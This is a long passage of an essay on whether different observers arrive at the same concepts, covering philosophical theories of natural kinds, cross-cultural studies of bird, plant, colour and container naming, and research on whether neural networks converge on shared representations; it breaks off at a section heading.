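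Scientists can still be wrong about natural kinds on this account. Doctors once treated hysteria as a disease of women in which childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Childlessness and these symptoms did not in fact cluster together, so the category did not help anyone make predictions.

Franklin-Hall avoids her own challenge by holding that the bottleneck principle is true because it fits best with our considered commitments about kinds. We can then discover it by reflecting on those commitments, without needing luck. A realist can fairly object that this makes the standard easier to meet without explaining how anyone could have met the original one.

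The account also needs a way to decide who counts as a neighbour. Franklin-Hall thinks we can judge this intuitively. Someone who shares all our scientific interests except for an interest in wombats is obviously closer to us than someone who cares only about how fast animals move. But we can't use intuitions about extreme cases to decide how to count the inquirers in between.

The share of inquirers that a category serves can depend on how finely their questions are divided, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten questions to ask about mammals. Grouping by species is the best way to answer seven of them, such as where the liver is and how long pregnancy lasts. Other groupings work better for the remaining three, which concern immunity. Imagine one inquirer for every possible choice of three questions, and say that species serve her well if they help with at least two of the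 three. Species then serve 98 of the 120 inquirers, or 82 per cent. Now suppose someone divides the three questions about immunity into nine narrower ones, making sixteen questions in all. Nothing about mammals has changed, but species now serve only a minority of inquirers, 224 of 560, or 40 per cent.

Counting aims therefore has the same problem that Watanabe found in counting properties. Franklin-Hall accepts that we, not the world, fix both the distances between inquirers and the point at which someone is too far away to be a neighbour. This is consistent with her anti-realism, but beings very unlike us would have different neighbours, and possibly different natural kinds, so her account gives little reason to expect them to agree with us.

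Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, object that nobody can check which categories merely possible inquirers would choose. This is a reasonable objection to the definition, but some inquirers with neighbouring aims are real. They include past scientists and scientists in other fields, and Franklin-Hall points out that many more will live in the future. If a category has survived several changes in what scientists want to explain, that is at least some evidence that it is a bottleneck.

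### Observers with other senses and goals

Differences in perception raise similar problems for the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth's conjecture that many kinds of mind would learn the same summaries of the world. Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when two observers form the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. In one of his examples, two systems with the same goals explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the system with the colour camera forms a concept of blue.

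Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to reply that they claim convergence only for observers who get roughly the same information from their surroundings. This reply deals with the cameras, but he thinks it makes the hypothesis much less interesting. Defenders would also have to require similar surroundings, memory limits and goals. With enough such conditions, they would be claiming only that identical observers form identical concepts.

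A defender of the hypothesis who commented on the post denied that observers need similar senses. On this view, the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge on the same concepts. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as people's abilities grew. The astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 by placing a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum. An observer with a black-and-white camera could learn about colour in a similar way. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell reproduced the colours of a ribbon from three black-and-white photographs, which Thomas Sutton had taken through red, green and blue filters.

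This reply is better because it allows observers to differ widely. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of ability. To avoid this, someone would have to say in advance how capable an observer must be to form a given concept.

Another commenter said that deafblind people use all the same concepts as other people, and cited Helen Keller, who learned to speak despite losing her sight and hearing as a small child. Her case shows that someone can grasp these concepts through touch. But she learned many of them from a teacher who could see and hear, so her case gives little evidence about what she would have discovered alone.

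In Harwood's most precise example, two systems with different goals play on a board of 6 × 6 squares, each black or white at random. Each system can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square beneath it. Both see the whole board, but both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for every square. System A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. System B scores points for black squares in the central 4 × 4 block and white squares around the rim. Harwood expects A to form the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*, and B the concepts *middle* and *rim*. He did not train any systems to test this, but the prediction is very plausible.

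The two sets of concepts are as different as they could be, because the mutual information between A's classification and B's is zero. The central block contains the same proportion of all the squares (16 of 36) as of those in the top half (8 of 18), so someone who knows which half a square is in learns nothing about whether it is in that block.

But the colours on this board are random, so an observer can't use one square's colour to predict another's. Two players have no pattern to share, and only their goals give them a reason to group the squares one way rather than another. The example shows that aims determine concepts where the world contains no clusters or useful summaries, but not that they would do so where such patterns exist. If the board always started with a black patch of unknown size and position, both players could use the concept of that patch to remember which squares needed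 flipping.

One reader added that if A and B played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts, because those concepts would help it predict the other's moves. The reader who defended the hypothesis said that if systems with different goals failed to converge on shared concepts, this would count against the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general ability and the systems acquire it. A system could still do without the shared concepts by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

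Harwood also reports Alex Altair's proposal that small changes in an observer's goals would change the observer's concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts would require vastly different goals. Proving this would require a way to measure how far apart two sets of goals are, and Franklin-Hall's notion of neighbours raises the same difficulty.

### People who respond to being classified

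People often know how others classify them and may behave differently as a result, whereas garlic doesn't change when botanists reclassify it. Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. Experts describe a type of person. Those who fit the description learn of it and begin to think of themselves differently, or other people begin to treat them differently. After a while they no longer fit the description, so the experts revise it, and the revised description can affect people too.

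Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists in the United States began to diagnose it again after most doctors had ignored it for decades. Their early patients usually had two or three personalities. According to Hacking, the average had reached 17 within a decade, as therapists, patients and the media spread ideas about how someone with the condition behaves. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association renamed it dissociative identity disorder. Hacking did not think this history showed that the patients were pretending or that their distress was unreal.

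Looping makes it harder for a category to support predictions. A psychiatrist's accurate findings about patients in 1975 might have been wrong about patients in 1985, partly because the findings had influenced what later patients and therapists expected. Hacking contrasted such categories with *quark*, since quarks can't react to how physicists classify them. He concluded that the human categories could not be natural kinds.

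Critics such as Rachel Cooper replied that this does not separate human kinds from natural ones. Doctors who classify a bacterium as dangerous treat it with antibiotics, and it may evolve resistance. Farmers who classify some cows as good milkers breed from them and so change the herd. Hacking could point out that neither the bacteria nor the cows respond to an idea. But a category can become unreliable either way, so it is not clear why this difference should matter to someone who wants to predict what its members will do.

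In *Capricious Kinds* (2020), Jessica Laimann argued that the problem is caprice, meaning that members of a category behave in ways existing theories did not lead anyone to expect. She agreed with the critics that change alone is not the problem. She explained caprice by arguing that many human categories are hybrids, which combine a base kind (people who are alike in some respect) with a social status that others give to those people. Researchers who think they are studying only the base kind will be surprised whenever the status affects the results.

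A school may classify some children as slow readers. The base kind is the group of children who find reading hard for a certain reason, and the status includes easier books and lower expectations. If these children fall further behind, a psychologist may think the reading difficulty typically causes this. She will then be puzzled by a school where the same label brings extra lessons and the children catch up. In the terms used earlier, the difficulty does not screen off the label from later results, because even someone who knows exactly how hard a child finds reading can predict the child's progress better by also knowing how the school has classified that child.

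Laimann's revision makes such categories easier to study than Hacking suggested. A researcher who separates the difficulty from the status can investigate how each works, and may find generalisations that hold in both schools. The revision also helps explain when independent observers would agree. Psychologists in two isolated countries might identify the same reading difficulty, but they would find the same hybrid category only if schools in both countries treated the children alike. Agreement within one country is weaker evidence than agreement between the two, because a shared label can help produce the behaviour that everyone then observes.

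### Whether to keep the term "natural kind"

In a lecture published in 2007, Hacking argued that philosophers should abandon the idea of natural kinds. He allowed that some classifications are more natural than others, but held that "there is no such thing as a natural kind". His main evidence was that philosophers had split into camps with incompatible theories and showed no sign of reaching agreement.

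In *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, Slater finds this argument weak. Early researchers also had incompatible theories of electricity, and electricity turned out to be real. He thinks philosophers disagree because they expect too much of a single theory. They want it to match how scientists classify things, cover all scientific categories and explain what in the world those categories correspond to. Essentialists have a clear account of what the chemical elements correspond to, but it doesn't fit species. Franklin-Hall's theory covers far more categories but explains less about what in the world makes them successful.

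Slater proposes that an account of natural kinds need not cover every useful category. A laboratory technician may sort machine runs by whether they are clean, and samples by whether they should be stored at −70 degrees Celsius. These categories are useful and not arbitrary, but nobody would think of them as natural kinds. Slater would reserve the term for categories with "rich inductive potential", whose members support many predictions about one another. This view is close to Mill's, and it is relevant to shared concepts because these are the categories that people with different interests are most likely to discover independently. Slater leaves open how rich the potential has to be, and there may be no sharp line.

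Some philosophers would rather replace "natural kind" with several narrower terms, such as "stable property cluster" and "categorical bottleneck". Slater answers them with a dilemma from Matthew Barker. If the things these terms cover have something important in common, there is a good reason to keep a general term. If they don't, it is unclear why philosophers should care about each of them. The second half is not very persuasive, because each idea might be useful for its own reasons, and Slater grants that the idea's defenders may be able to show this.

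Ingo Brigandt wants to drop the term for a different reason. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking about "Natural Kinds"* (2020), he argues that philosophers should study each kind together with the human aims that lead people to refer to it, including environmental, ethical and political ones. His examples include species, race, gender and personality disorders. Where biologists draw the line between two species can decide which animals a conservation law protects. Brigandt worries that the word "natural" hides these aims and the social processes for which people are responsible. Slater's narrower use of the term would not remove this worry, because the way people treat those they put in a category such as race can make that category support many predictions.

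Chakravartty raises a problem for philosophers who keep the term "natural kind" and also call themselves realists. He takes realism about kinds to require that the categories themselves exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. On this view, a category fails the requirement if our interests help to make it a kind, even if the causes behind it are real. He therefore counts Boyd's theory as a form of conventionalism, because Boyd made natural kinds depend on a fit between human practices and causes. He finds Magnus's position ambiguous. Magnus thinks that a category is a natural kind for a field of inquiry if scientists in that field would be less successful without it. Magnus writes that the existence of kinds does not depend on us, but also that the kinds will be "things that depend on us" because science is something we do.

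Magnus's two statements seem compatible if our interests only determine which categories we need, not whether those categories fit the world. Chakravartty would accept that the fit is real but reply that this is realism about causes and similarities, not about kinds.

He also considers realists who, like Dupré, accept a huge number of overlapping kinds. If they try to limit the number by favouring scientific or important categories, he thinks they are only reflecting human preferences, which makes them conventionalists. If they accept every category that supports predictions, they have to include money, and so claim that it exists independently of what people think, when it obviously exists only because people treat it as money.

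I don't find the second half of this argument convincing. A realist could accept every category that supports predictions except those that, like money, exist only because people believe in them. Chakravartty uses the same test to identify money as a problem, so he can hardly object that a realist can't use it. The realist would end up with an enormous number of kinds, which is unattractive but not incoherent.

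Much of this dispute also depends on how much "realism" should cover. Chakravartty accepts that statements about kinds can be objectively true. He compares them to statements about tables made by a philosopher who believes that only particles exist, but who can still agree that a table is a metre high because the particles are arranged in the right way. Similarly, the clusters and causes that make it true that horses are alike could exist even if there were no further thing called a kind. This is compatible with weak realism, which is all that shared concepts require.

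Ereshefsky and Reydon try to give purposes and the world equal weight. On their account, a classification picks out natural kinds if it does what scientists want it to do and succeeds because of some feature of the world, not merely because of what people think. The purpose need not be to find causes, or even to make predictions. For example, biologists who reconstruct the tree of life count two recently separated populations as different branches even while their members remain almost identical. Chakravartty replies that biologists identify the branches in order to explain and infer what happened in evolution, and that doing so is also a kind of inductive success. He seems right about that example, but his reply stretches induction well beyond expecting one member of a kind to resemble another.

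Slater objects that the account doesn't specify which features of the world matter, so it explains much less than a theory of clusters does. Ereshefsky and Reydon accept that the features will vary from one classification to another. In one of their examples, microbiologists who need groups they can easily recognise again sort bacteria by genetic markers, without claiming that the markers cause the other traits. For many years, bacteriologists counted two strains as one species if at least about 70 per cent of their DNA matched in a standard laboratory test. How closely two strains match is a fact about the bacteria, but scientists with the same purpose and test could have chosen 60 per cent and had a classification that worked about as well.

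## Whether human groups arrive at the same categories

Microbiologists could all adopt a 70 per cent rule because they read one another's papers. Researchers have looked for agreement that contact cannot explain by comparing how distant peoples name living things, colours and household objects. They have also brought strangers together in online experiments to see how agreement forms. In each case, the question is how much of the agreement comes from the world, from human eyes and brains, and from communication.

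### Birds and plants

In 1928 the German ornithologist Ernst Mayr went to the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea to collect birds. He later recalled that the people he lived with had 136 names for the 137 species he could distinguish, and that they confused only two plain-looking warblers. In the 1960s Jared Diamond, an American physiologist who also studied birds, recorded about 110 names for about 120 species among the Fore people of the New Guinea highlands. Most names matched one species each.

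Contact can't easily explain this agreement, because Mayr had learned to classify birds in European museums and the hunters had learned in their own forest. They shared human eyes and ears, but a quirk of human vision would not produce boundaries that match the ones biologists find by studying DNA and which birds breed with each other. The bird counts are therefore good evidence that the world supplies some of the categories.

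Birds are also an easy case because they are conspicuous and the species in one valley usually have clear gaps between them. Those gaps can disappear when someone follows a species across a continent, as with the greenish warblers around the Tibetan Plateau. Neither the Fore nor the people of the Arfak Mountains had any reason to do that.

The results for plants are more mixed. The American anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied the plant names used by Tzeltal Maya farmers in southern Mexico. In 1966 they reported that only about a third of the names they sampled matched one botanical species each. By 1974 their figure was about three-fifths, largely because they compared names at the level of "oak" and left out finer subdivisions. How well two classifications agree therefore depends a good deal on which names the investigator compares.

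Berlin came to think that people name the plants and animals that stand out most, whether or not they are useful. One objection is that uses also shape the categories. Tzeltal farmers divided important crops more finely than botanists did, and often gave a single name to several wild species of little use. According to Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, the philosopher David Ludwig deals with such cases by distinguishing several sorts of folk category. These include "convergent" categories, which recur in different cultures because they track the same features of the world, and "practice-dependent" ones, which reflect both the properties of the organisms and what people do with them. Ludwig regards both as non-arbitrary, but only the convergent ones would lead us to expect the same category in distant communities.

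The Kalam people of New Guinea do not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as a bird. A Kalam hunter and a zoologist would easily agree on which animals are cassowaries but disagree about what to group them with. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer argued in 1967 that the cassowary's appearance only partly explained the Kalam classification, since the Kalam also hunted it under special rules and gave it a special place in their ideas about kinship.

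The anthropologist Scott Atran gives human psychology a larger role. He thinks people everywhere innately assume that each living kind has a hidden nature that makes its members alike. In the 1990s he and his colleagues asked Itzaj Maya villagers in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort local mammals, and both groups' classifications closely resembled those of zoologists. But when asked which animals a disease was likely to affect, the villagers relied much more than the students on where animals live and what they eat.

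Atran may well be right that people assume every kind of bird has a hidden nature, but that assumption alone can't explain why different groups agree on the kinds. People who make it still have to look at the birds to find out how many kinds there are.

### The World Color Survey

Colours are a better test of what human makeup contributes, because the spectrum has no gaps. In 1969 Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that languages add basic colour terms in a roughly fixed order. They begin by distinguishing dark from light, then add red, then green and yellow, then blue, and later the rest. Most of the original data came from bilingual people near San Francisco, so English could have influenced their answers.

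Berlin and Kay then organised the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes its design. Interviewers showed 330 coloured chips, one at a time in a fixed random order, to an average of 24 people per language, about 2,640 in all, who named the colour of each chip. In a second task, participants picked the best examples of each colour term. They came from non-industrial societies and mostly spoke only one language, so contact with English is a much less likely explanation for any similarities in their colour categories.

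Speakers of the same language often disagree about what to call a colour. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports how members of the Hadza, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania, named 23 coloured tiles. The average person named only about half the tiles, and different people gave each tile about eight different names. But when one person gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within one of the colour categories common in other languages 74 per cent of the time. For Somali speakers the figure was 85 per cent.

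Each Hadza speaker had some of the common categories, but none had all of them. This counts against the idea that everyone is born with a complete set and only has to learn the words. It fits better with a weaker shared tendency to see certain colours as alike. The 74 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a group of two or three tiles will sometimes fall inside a large category by chance.

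### Colour names as compression

A shared tendency to see certain colours as alike would not by itself explain why some languages have three colour terms and others eleven. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, proposed that every language balances the simplicity of its vocabulary against how well listeners can tell which colour a speaker means.

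They imagined a speaker who has a colour in mind and says one word to a listener. The speaker can't identify the shade perfectly, so her "meaning" is a set of probabilities over the chips, highest for the one she saw and falling off for those that look less similar. The vocabulary is efficient if it minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the meaning the speaker wants to convey. Some meanings come up more often than others, and p(m) is the probability of each.
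- W is the word she uses. A vocabulary is a rule q(w|m) that gives the probability of each word for each meaning.
- U is the colour itself.
- I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how many bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning.
- I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how many bits the word gives the listener about the colour.
- β is the weight placed on accuracy.

This is the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another. When β is 1 or less, no vocabulary scores better than one with a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every meaning gets its own word.

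Very different vocabularies can all be efficient. Suppose, for example, that there are only four shades, two reds and two blues, and people need to mention each equally often. A speaker who sees one shade is 70 per cent sure which it is, and assigns the remaining 30 per cent probability to the other shade of the same hue.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
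| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| One word for the first red and first blue, one for the other two | 1 | 0.12 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.12 |

Of these four, the single word is best if β is below 1, the red–blue vocabulary if β is between 1 and about 8.4, and the four words if β is higher. All three reach the theoretical limit, because no other vocabulary could be as accurate with less complexity. Their speakers have different concepts only because they value accuracy differently. The vocabulary that mixes reds with blues is far from the limit and is not the best choice at any value of β.

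Zaslavsky and her colleagues calculated the limit for the 330 chips and compared it with the 110 languages of the survey and with English. They placed the colours in a standard space whose distances approximate how different two colours look to people. For each language, they found the β that brought it closest to the limit. All the languages were close, with a β only slightly above 1.

To test whether any sensible way of naming colours would be close to the limit, the researchers made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour categories the same distance around the circle of hues. A variant might have a category that runs from the middle of red to the middle of yellow. In 93 per cent of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all its variants. This is strong evidence that the positions of the boundaries matter, as well as their number.

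The model also predicts that boundaries should be gradual. In the most efficient vocabularies,

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) exp(−β D[m ‖ m̂]),

where q(w) is how often people use the word, m̂ is what a listener would understand by it, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. As a colour moves away from the typical blue, the probability that a speaker will call it "blue" falls smoothly. An earlier model by some of the same researchers predicted sharp boundaries. Compared with that model, the new one reduced the average gap between real languages and the optimum by 74 per cent and the mismatch in naming patterns by 61 per cent. It did little better on the most common name for each chip.

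As β gradually increases, the most efficient vocabulary gains new categories at certain points, in an order that roughly follows Berlin and Kay's. This suggests how a language could add colour terms over the centuries and stay efficient throughout.

### What explains the colour categories

The chips form a continuum, and the model measures how similar they look to people, so most of the agreement between languages seems to come from the way humans are built. Communication also matters, because speakers of the same language have to understand one another. That need can lead two languages to similar categories without any contact between them, so communication plays a different role here than it did for the two villages.

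Colour names seem to depend more on what people want to talk about than on which colours are common around them, though how common colours are might still contribute. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data how often people need to mention each colour, and tested the estimate on languages they had left out. Their estimate predicted colour names better than estimates based on how often colours appear in images. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, report that word frequencies in English texts worked about as well as the naming data.

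But these analyses assume that the need to mention each colour is the same in every language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call for estimating this need separately for each culture, which might show that some differences between languages reflect different needs rather than different values of β. Without such estimates, it will be hard to tell whether languages have similar colour categories because their speakers share perception or because they share interests.

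Researchers have also criticised the measure of complexity. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a 2025 study by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen, which showed that adding synonyms to a language often doesn't increase its complexity on this measure. If people choose between "blue" and an exact synonym by tossing a coin, each word conveys as much about the colour as "blue" did alone, although a child has one more word to learn. The measure also doesn't depend on the shape of categories when each meaning always gets the same word. In the four-shade example, the sensible two-word vocabulary and the strange one both have a complexity of 1 bit and differ only in accuracy.

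Gärdenfors thought natural concepts are convex regions of a similarity space. Recent studies disagree about how much convexity matters. Koshevoy and Szymanik found in 2025 that convexity predicted how close a vocabulary was to the optimum better than either complexity or accuracy alone, though they measured the optimum differently. In 2026 Imel and Zaslavsky found that efficiency distinguished real colour vocabularies from invented ones better than convexity did, and that convexity added little. They also showed that neither property implies the other.

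Even a perfect fit would not show that a need for efficiency shaped the languages. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call most explanations of this sort "how-possibly" explanations, which identify a process that could have produced the pattern. Records of how a language changed are better evidence. Researchers recorded how speakers of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, named colours on two occasions 40 years apart. In that time the language gained new and finer colour terms but stayed close to the limit of efficiency. Without pressure to be efficient, it might have drifted away from that limit, though Nafaanra is only one language.

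Simulations offer another check. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) models both learners passing a vocabulary down the generations and speakers using it to communicate. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, work of this kind shows that either process can produce efficient vocabularies, but that the two together produce the most human-like ones. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks playing a colour-discrimination game also developed vocabularies that resembled human languages in accuracy and complexity. This happened only when the networks had to use separate symbols, like words. Efficient colour naming may therefore not require human biology, even if the particular boundaries between colours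 do.

The same model can be applied to things that do have gaps between them, such as animals. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that the model's efficient vocabularies, ordered from simple to complex, partly matched the order in which languages tend to acquire broad animal terms, such as words for birds and fish.

### Bottles, jars and boxes

People design containers for their own purposes, so we might expect different cultures to classify them differently. In a 1999 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues, speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 common containers shown in photographs. They also sorted the photographs into piles by physical, functional and overall similarity.

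The names differed greatly. Grouped by their most common names, the objects fell into seven categories in English, fifteen in Spanish and five in Chinese. One Chinese category contained 40 of the 60 objects, including many that English speakers divided between "bottle" and "jar". The largest Spanish category contained 28. Some narrower categories did not fit within a single broader one, so merging or splitting categories would not always translate one language's names into another's.

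When sorting the containers, speakers of all three languages largely agreed on which ones resembled one another, much more than they agreed on names. This fits Quine's view that people can agree on which things are more alike and still draw the boundaries between kinds in different places.

The similarity judgements could reflect the objects themselves, since a shampoo bottle really is more like a bottle of washing-up liquid than like a biscuit tin. They could also reflect human vision, or shared experience with the mass-produced containers that people use in all three countries. The names probably depend more on each language's history. Once people call a glass container a "bottle", they may extend the word to a plastic one with the same use, and then to others that resemble the plastic one. Speakers of another language could start with a different object and extend its name to a different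 set of containers.

Names are therefore a poor guide to how far people share concepts. The sorting task showed that Spanish and Chinese speakers see containers in largely similar ways, but an anthropologist who had only dictionaries of the two languages would conclude that they see them very differently.

### Large groups and unfamiliar shapes

None of these studies could change how people communicated. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) did so in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* by asking strangers to name shapes that nobody had seen before. The 1,500 images formed a continuum with no natural boundaries.

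The researchers recruited 1,480 native English speakers in the United States and assigned them to 80 pairs and to larger groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50, with 15 groups of each size. In each round, two members of a group saw the same three shapes. One typed a label of up to six characters for a highlighted shape, and the other guessed which shape it was. Both earned 10 cents for a correct guess and lost 1 cent for a wrong one. They played at least 100 rounds, and in the larger groups their partner changed at random.

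Although the participants came up with nearly 5,000 labels, any two groups of 50 shared on average 50 per cent of the labels they settled on, compared with only 6 per cent for two separate pairs. The large groups also seemed to divide the continuum at similar places, since a statistical test found no clear difference between them. Giving pairs more rounds only made them more attached to their own labels.

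Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by a tipping point. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, while most occurred to very few. They assumed that a label spreads once about a quarter of a group has thought of it independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of people would call a certain shape a "crab" and 5 per cent would call it "sumo". In a pair, one person is enough to reach a quarter, so "sumo" reaches the threshold in about one pair in ten. In a group of 50, it needs 13 people, which would happen in fewer than one group in a million. "Crab" reaches the threshold in 64 per cent of pairs and 99 per cent of groups of 50.

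A large group therefore filters out unusual suggestions. Another test suggests that people don't settle on "crab" only because it fits the shape better. In six groups of 24, the researchers instructed 37 per cent of the members to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for the shapes that people usually called "crab". Members still suggested "crab" in every group, but "sumo" became the dominant label in all six. These groups shared 58 per cent of their labels with one another, compared with 35 per cent for ordinary groups of the same size.

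So communication can produce agreement between groups that have never met, even when the world provides no boundaries. But in this experiment it did so by amplifying tendencies the participants already shared. They all lived in one country, spoke one language, and had probably seen many of the same pictures of crabs and rabbits. Large groups from a place without crabs might also have agreed with one another, but on a different label. The experiment helps explain how a weak shared tendency becomes a firm category, but not how people with different starting points could reach the same category.

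Comparing labels may also miss some agreement. If one pair used "bunny" for exactly the shapes that another pair called "rabbit", the two pairs would count as having no label in common, even though they had formed the same category.

### Different concepts behind the same word

People who use the same word may still understand it differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist among people in the United States. Half of their 1,799 participants answered questions about animals and half about politicians.

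Each participant had one target animal, such as *finch*, and saw all 36 pairs that can be made from nine other animals. For each pair, they said which animal was more similar to the target, for example whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to a finch. They answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing.

The researchers then sorted the participants into clusters whose members gave similar answers. They did not fix the number of clusters in advance. Their statistical method added a cluster only if it explained the answers much better, and it allowed for the 12 per cent of answers that people changed. With about 100 people per word, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician concept. To estimate how many more versions existed in the wider population, they used a formula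 from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. This gave totals of up to about 50.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people instead answered yes-or-no questions about whether an animal or politician had each of 105 features. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. The method found 6 to 11 versions of each animal concept and 6 to 16 of each politician concept, similar to the first result.

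These counts show that people's associations differ in stable ways, but the exact numbers are less certain because the model treats the 36 comparisons as separate when they are closely related. Someone who thinks of penguins as unusually finch-like may answer as many as eight of them differently for that reason alone. If people differ gradually in how finch-like they find penguins, the method could divide them into several clusters even though there are no sharply distinct concepts.

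Marti and colleagues also report a puzzling figure. They put agreement between people at 50 per cent on average, and at between 33 and 62 per cent for individual words. They take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has only two possible answers, two people picked at random will agree at least about half the time, however opinion is divided. Simple agreement could not be as low as 33 per cent for any word, so the figure must measure something else. The cluster estimates are more useful. Depending on the word, the chance that two people belong to the same cluster ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians.

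Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. They usually guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. If people rarely notice that others' concepts differ from their own, they have little reason to correct the differences.

This variety is compatible with the study of containers, where speakers of different languages largely agreed about similarity, because Malt and her colleagues compared whole groups rather than individuals. If half the people in each of two towns think a finch is more like a penguin than like a chicken, the towns agree perfectly, even though neighbours in either town disagree about half the time. The colour studies also average over speakers, which hides much of the variety found among the Hadza.

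The results for novel shapes are also compatible with this variety. Players in the Grouping Game earned money whenever the listener chose the right shape, whatever else "crab" brought to mind. In ordinary conversation, too, people can often agree on what a word refers to while differing in what else they associate with it. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a chicken would probably still pick out the same finches from a set of birds, though Marti and colleagues did not test this.

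## Whether neural networks arrive at the same representations

Nobody can look directly at a person's concept of a finch, so Marti and colleagues had to infer it from dozens of comparisons between other animals. Neural networks are easier to examine, because a network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers that researchers can read in full. This list is the network's representation of the input. The third number in one network's list has nothing to do with the third number in another's, so researchers instead compare which inputs each network treats as alike.

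### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The present debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable. They expected this even of networks that learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They proposed that the representations are converging on a single statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learned enough about them would recover the structure of whatever casts them.

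Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations are good for a hundred tasks than for ten, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. The second is capacity. A larger network can express more solutions, so it is more likely to reach the best one, if there is a single best one. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which would keep them from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

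The arguments from tasks and capacity apply to networks with broad and similar aims. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, as Huh and colleagues accept. The appeal to simplicity faces the same problem as "green" and "grue", because what is simple for a network depends on how people built it. A bias toward simplicity could therefore make the representations of similar networks more alike without making them match the world any better.

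### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. To compare a vision network with a language network, a researcher needs a set of pictures with captions:

1. Give every picture to the vision network and every caption to the language network, and record the representations.
2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar representations.
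3. For each caption, find the ten other captions with the most similar representations.
4. Count how many items are on both lists of neighbours, and divide by ten.
5. Average the results over all the items.

If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two networks, and there are *n* items, the score is

(1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Suppose one item is a photograph of a ferry, and the two networks' lists of its ten nearest neighbours have two items in common. The ferry's score is 0.2. If there are 1,000 items and the networks' representations are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a 10 in 999 chance of being on the other, so the average score will be about 0.01.

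Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on a wide range of new tasks agreed more than models that did badly. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, which means that the networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is still about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

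The score also depends on how many items there are. A set of 1,000 varied pictures may include only a few boats, so two networks can agree about the ferry just by grouping boats together. With a million pictures, they would have to agree on which of thousands of boats were most like the ferry. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that agreement drops sharply as the set grows unless *k* grows in proportion, for example from the nearest 10 in 1,000 to the nearest 10,000 in a million. Chance agreement falls too, so a low score on a large set may still be well above chance. But Koepke and colleagues concluded that the original test, which used 1,024 pairs, had captured only coarse structure. They also found that the improvement with stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

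All these scores are averages, and some pictures may produce much more agreement than others. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) therefore introduces a measure of how similarly vision models represent a single picture.

### Correcting for chance

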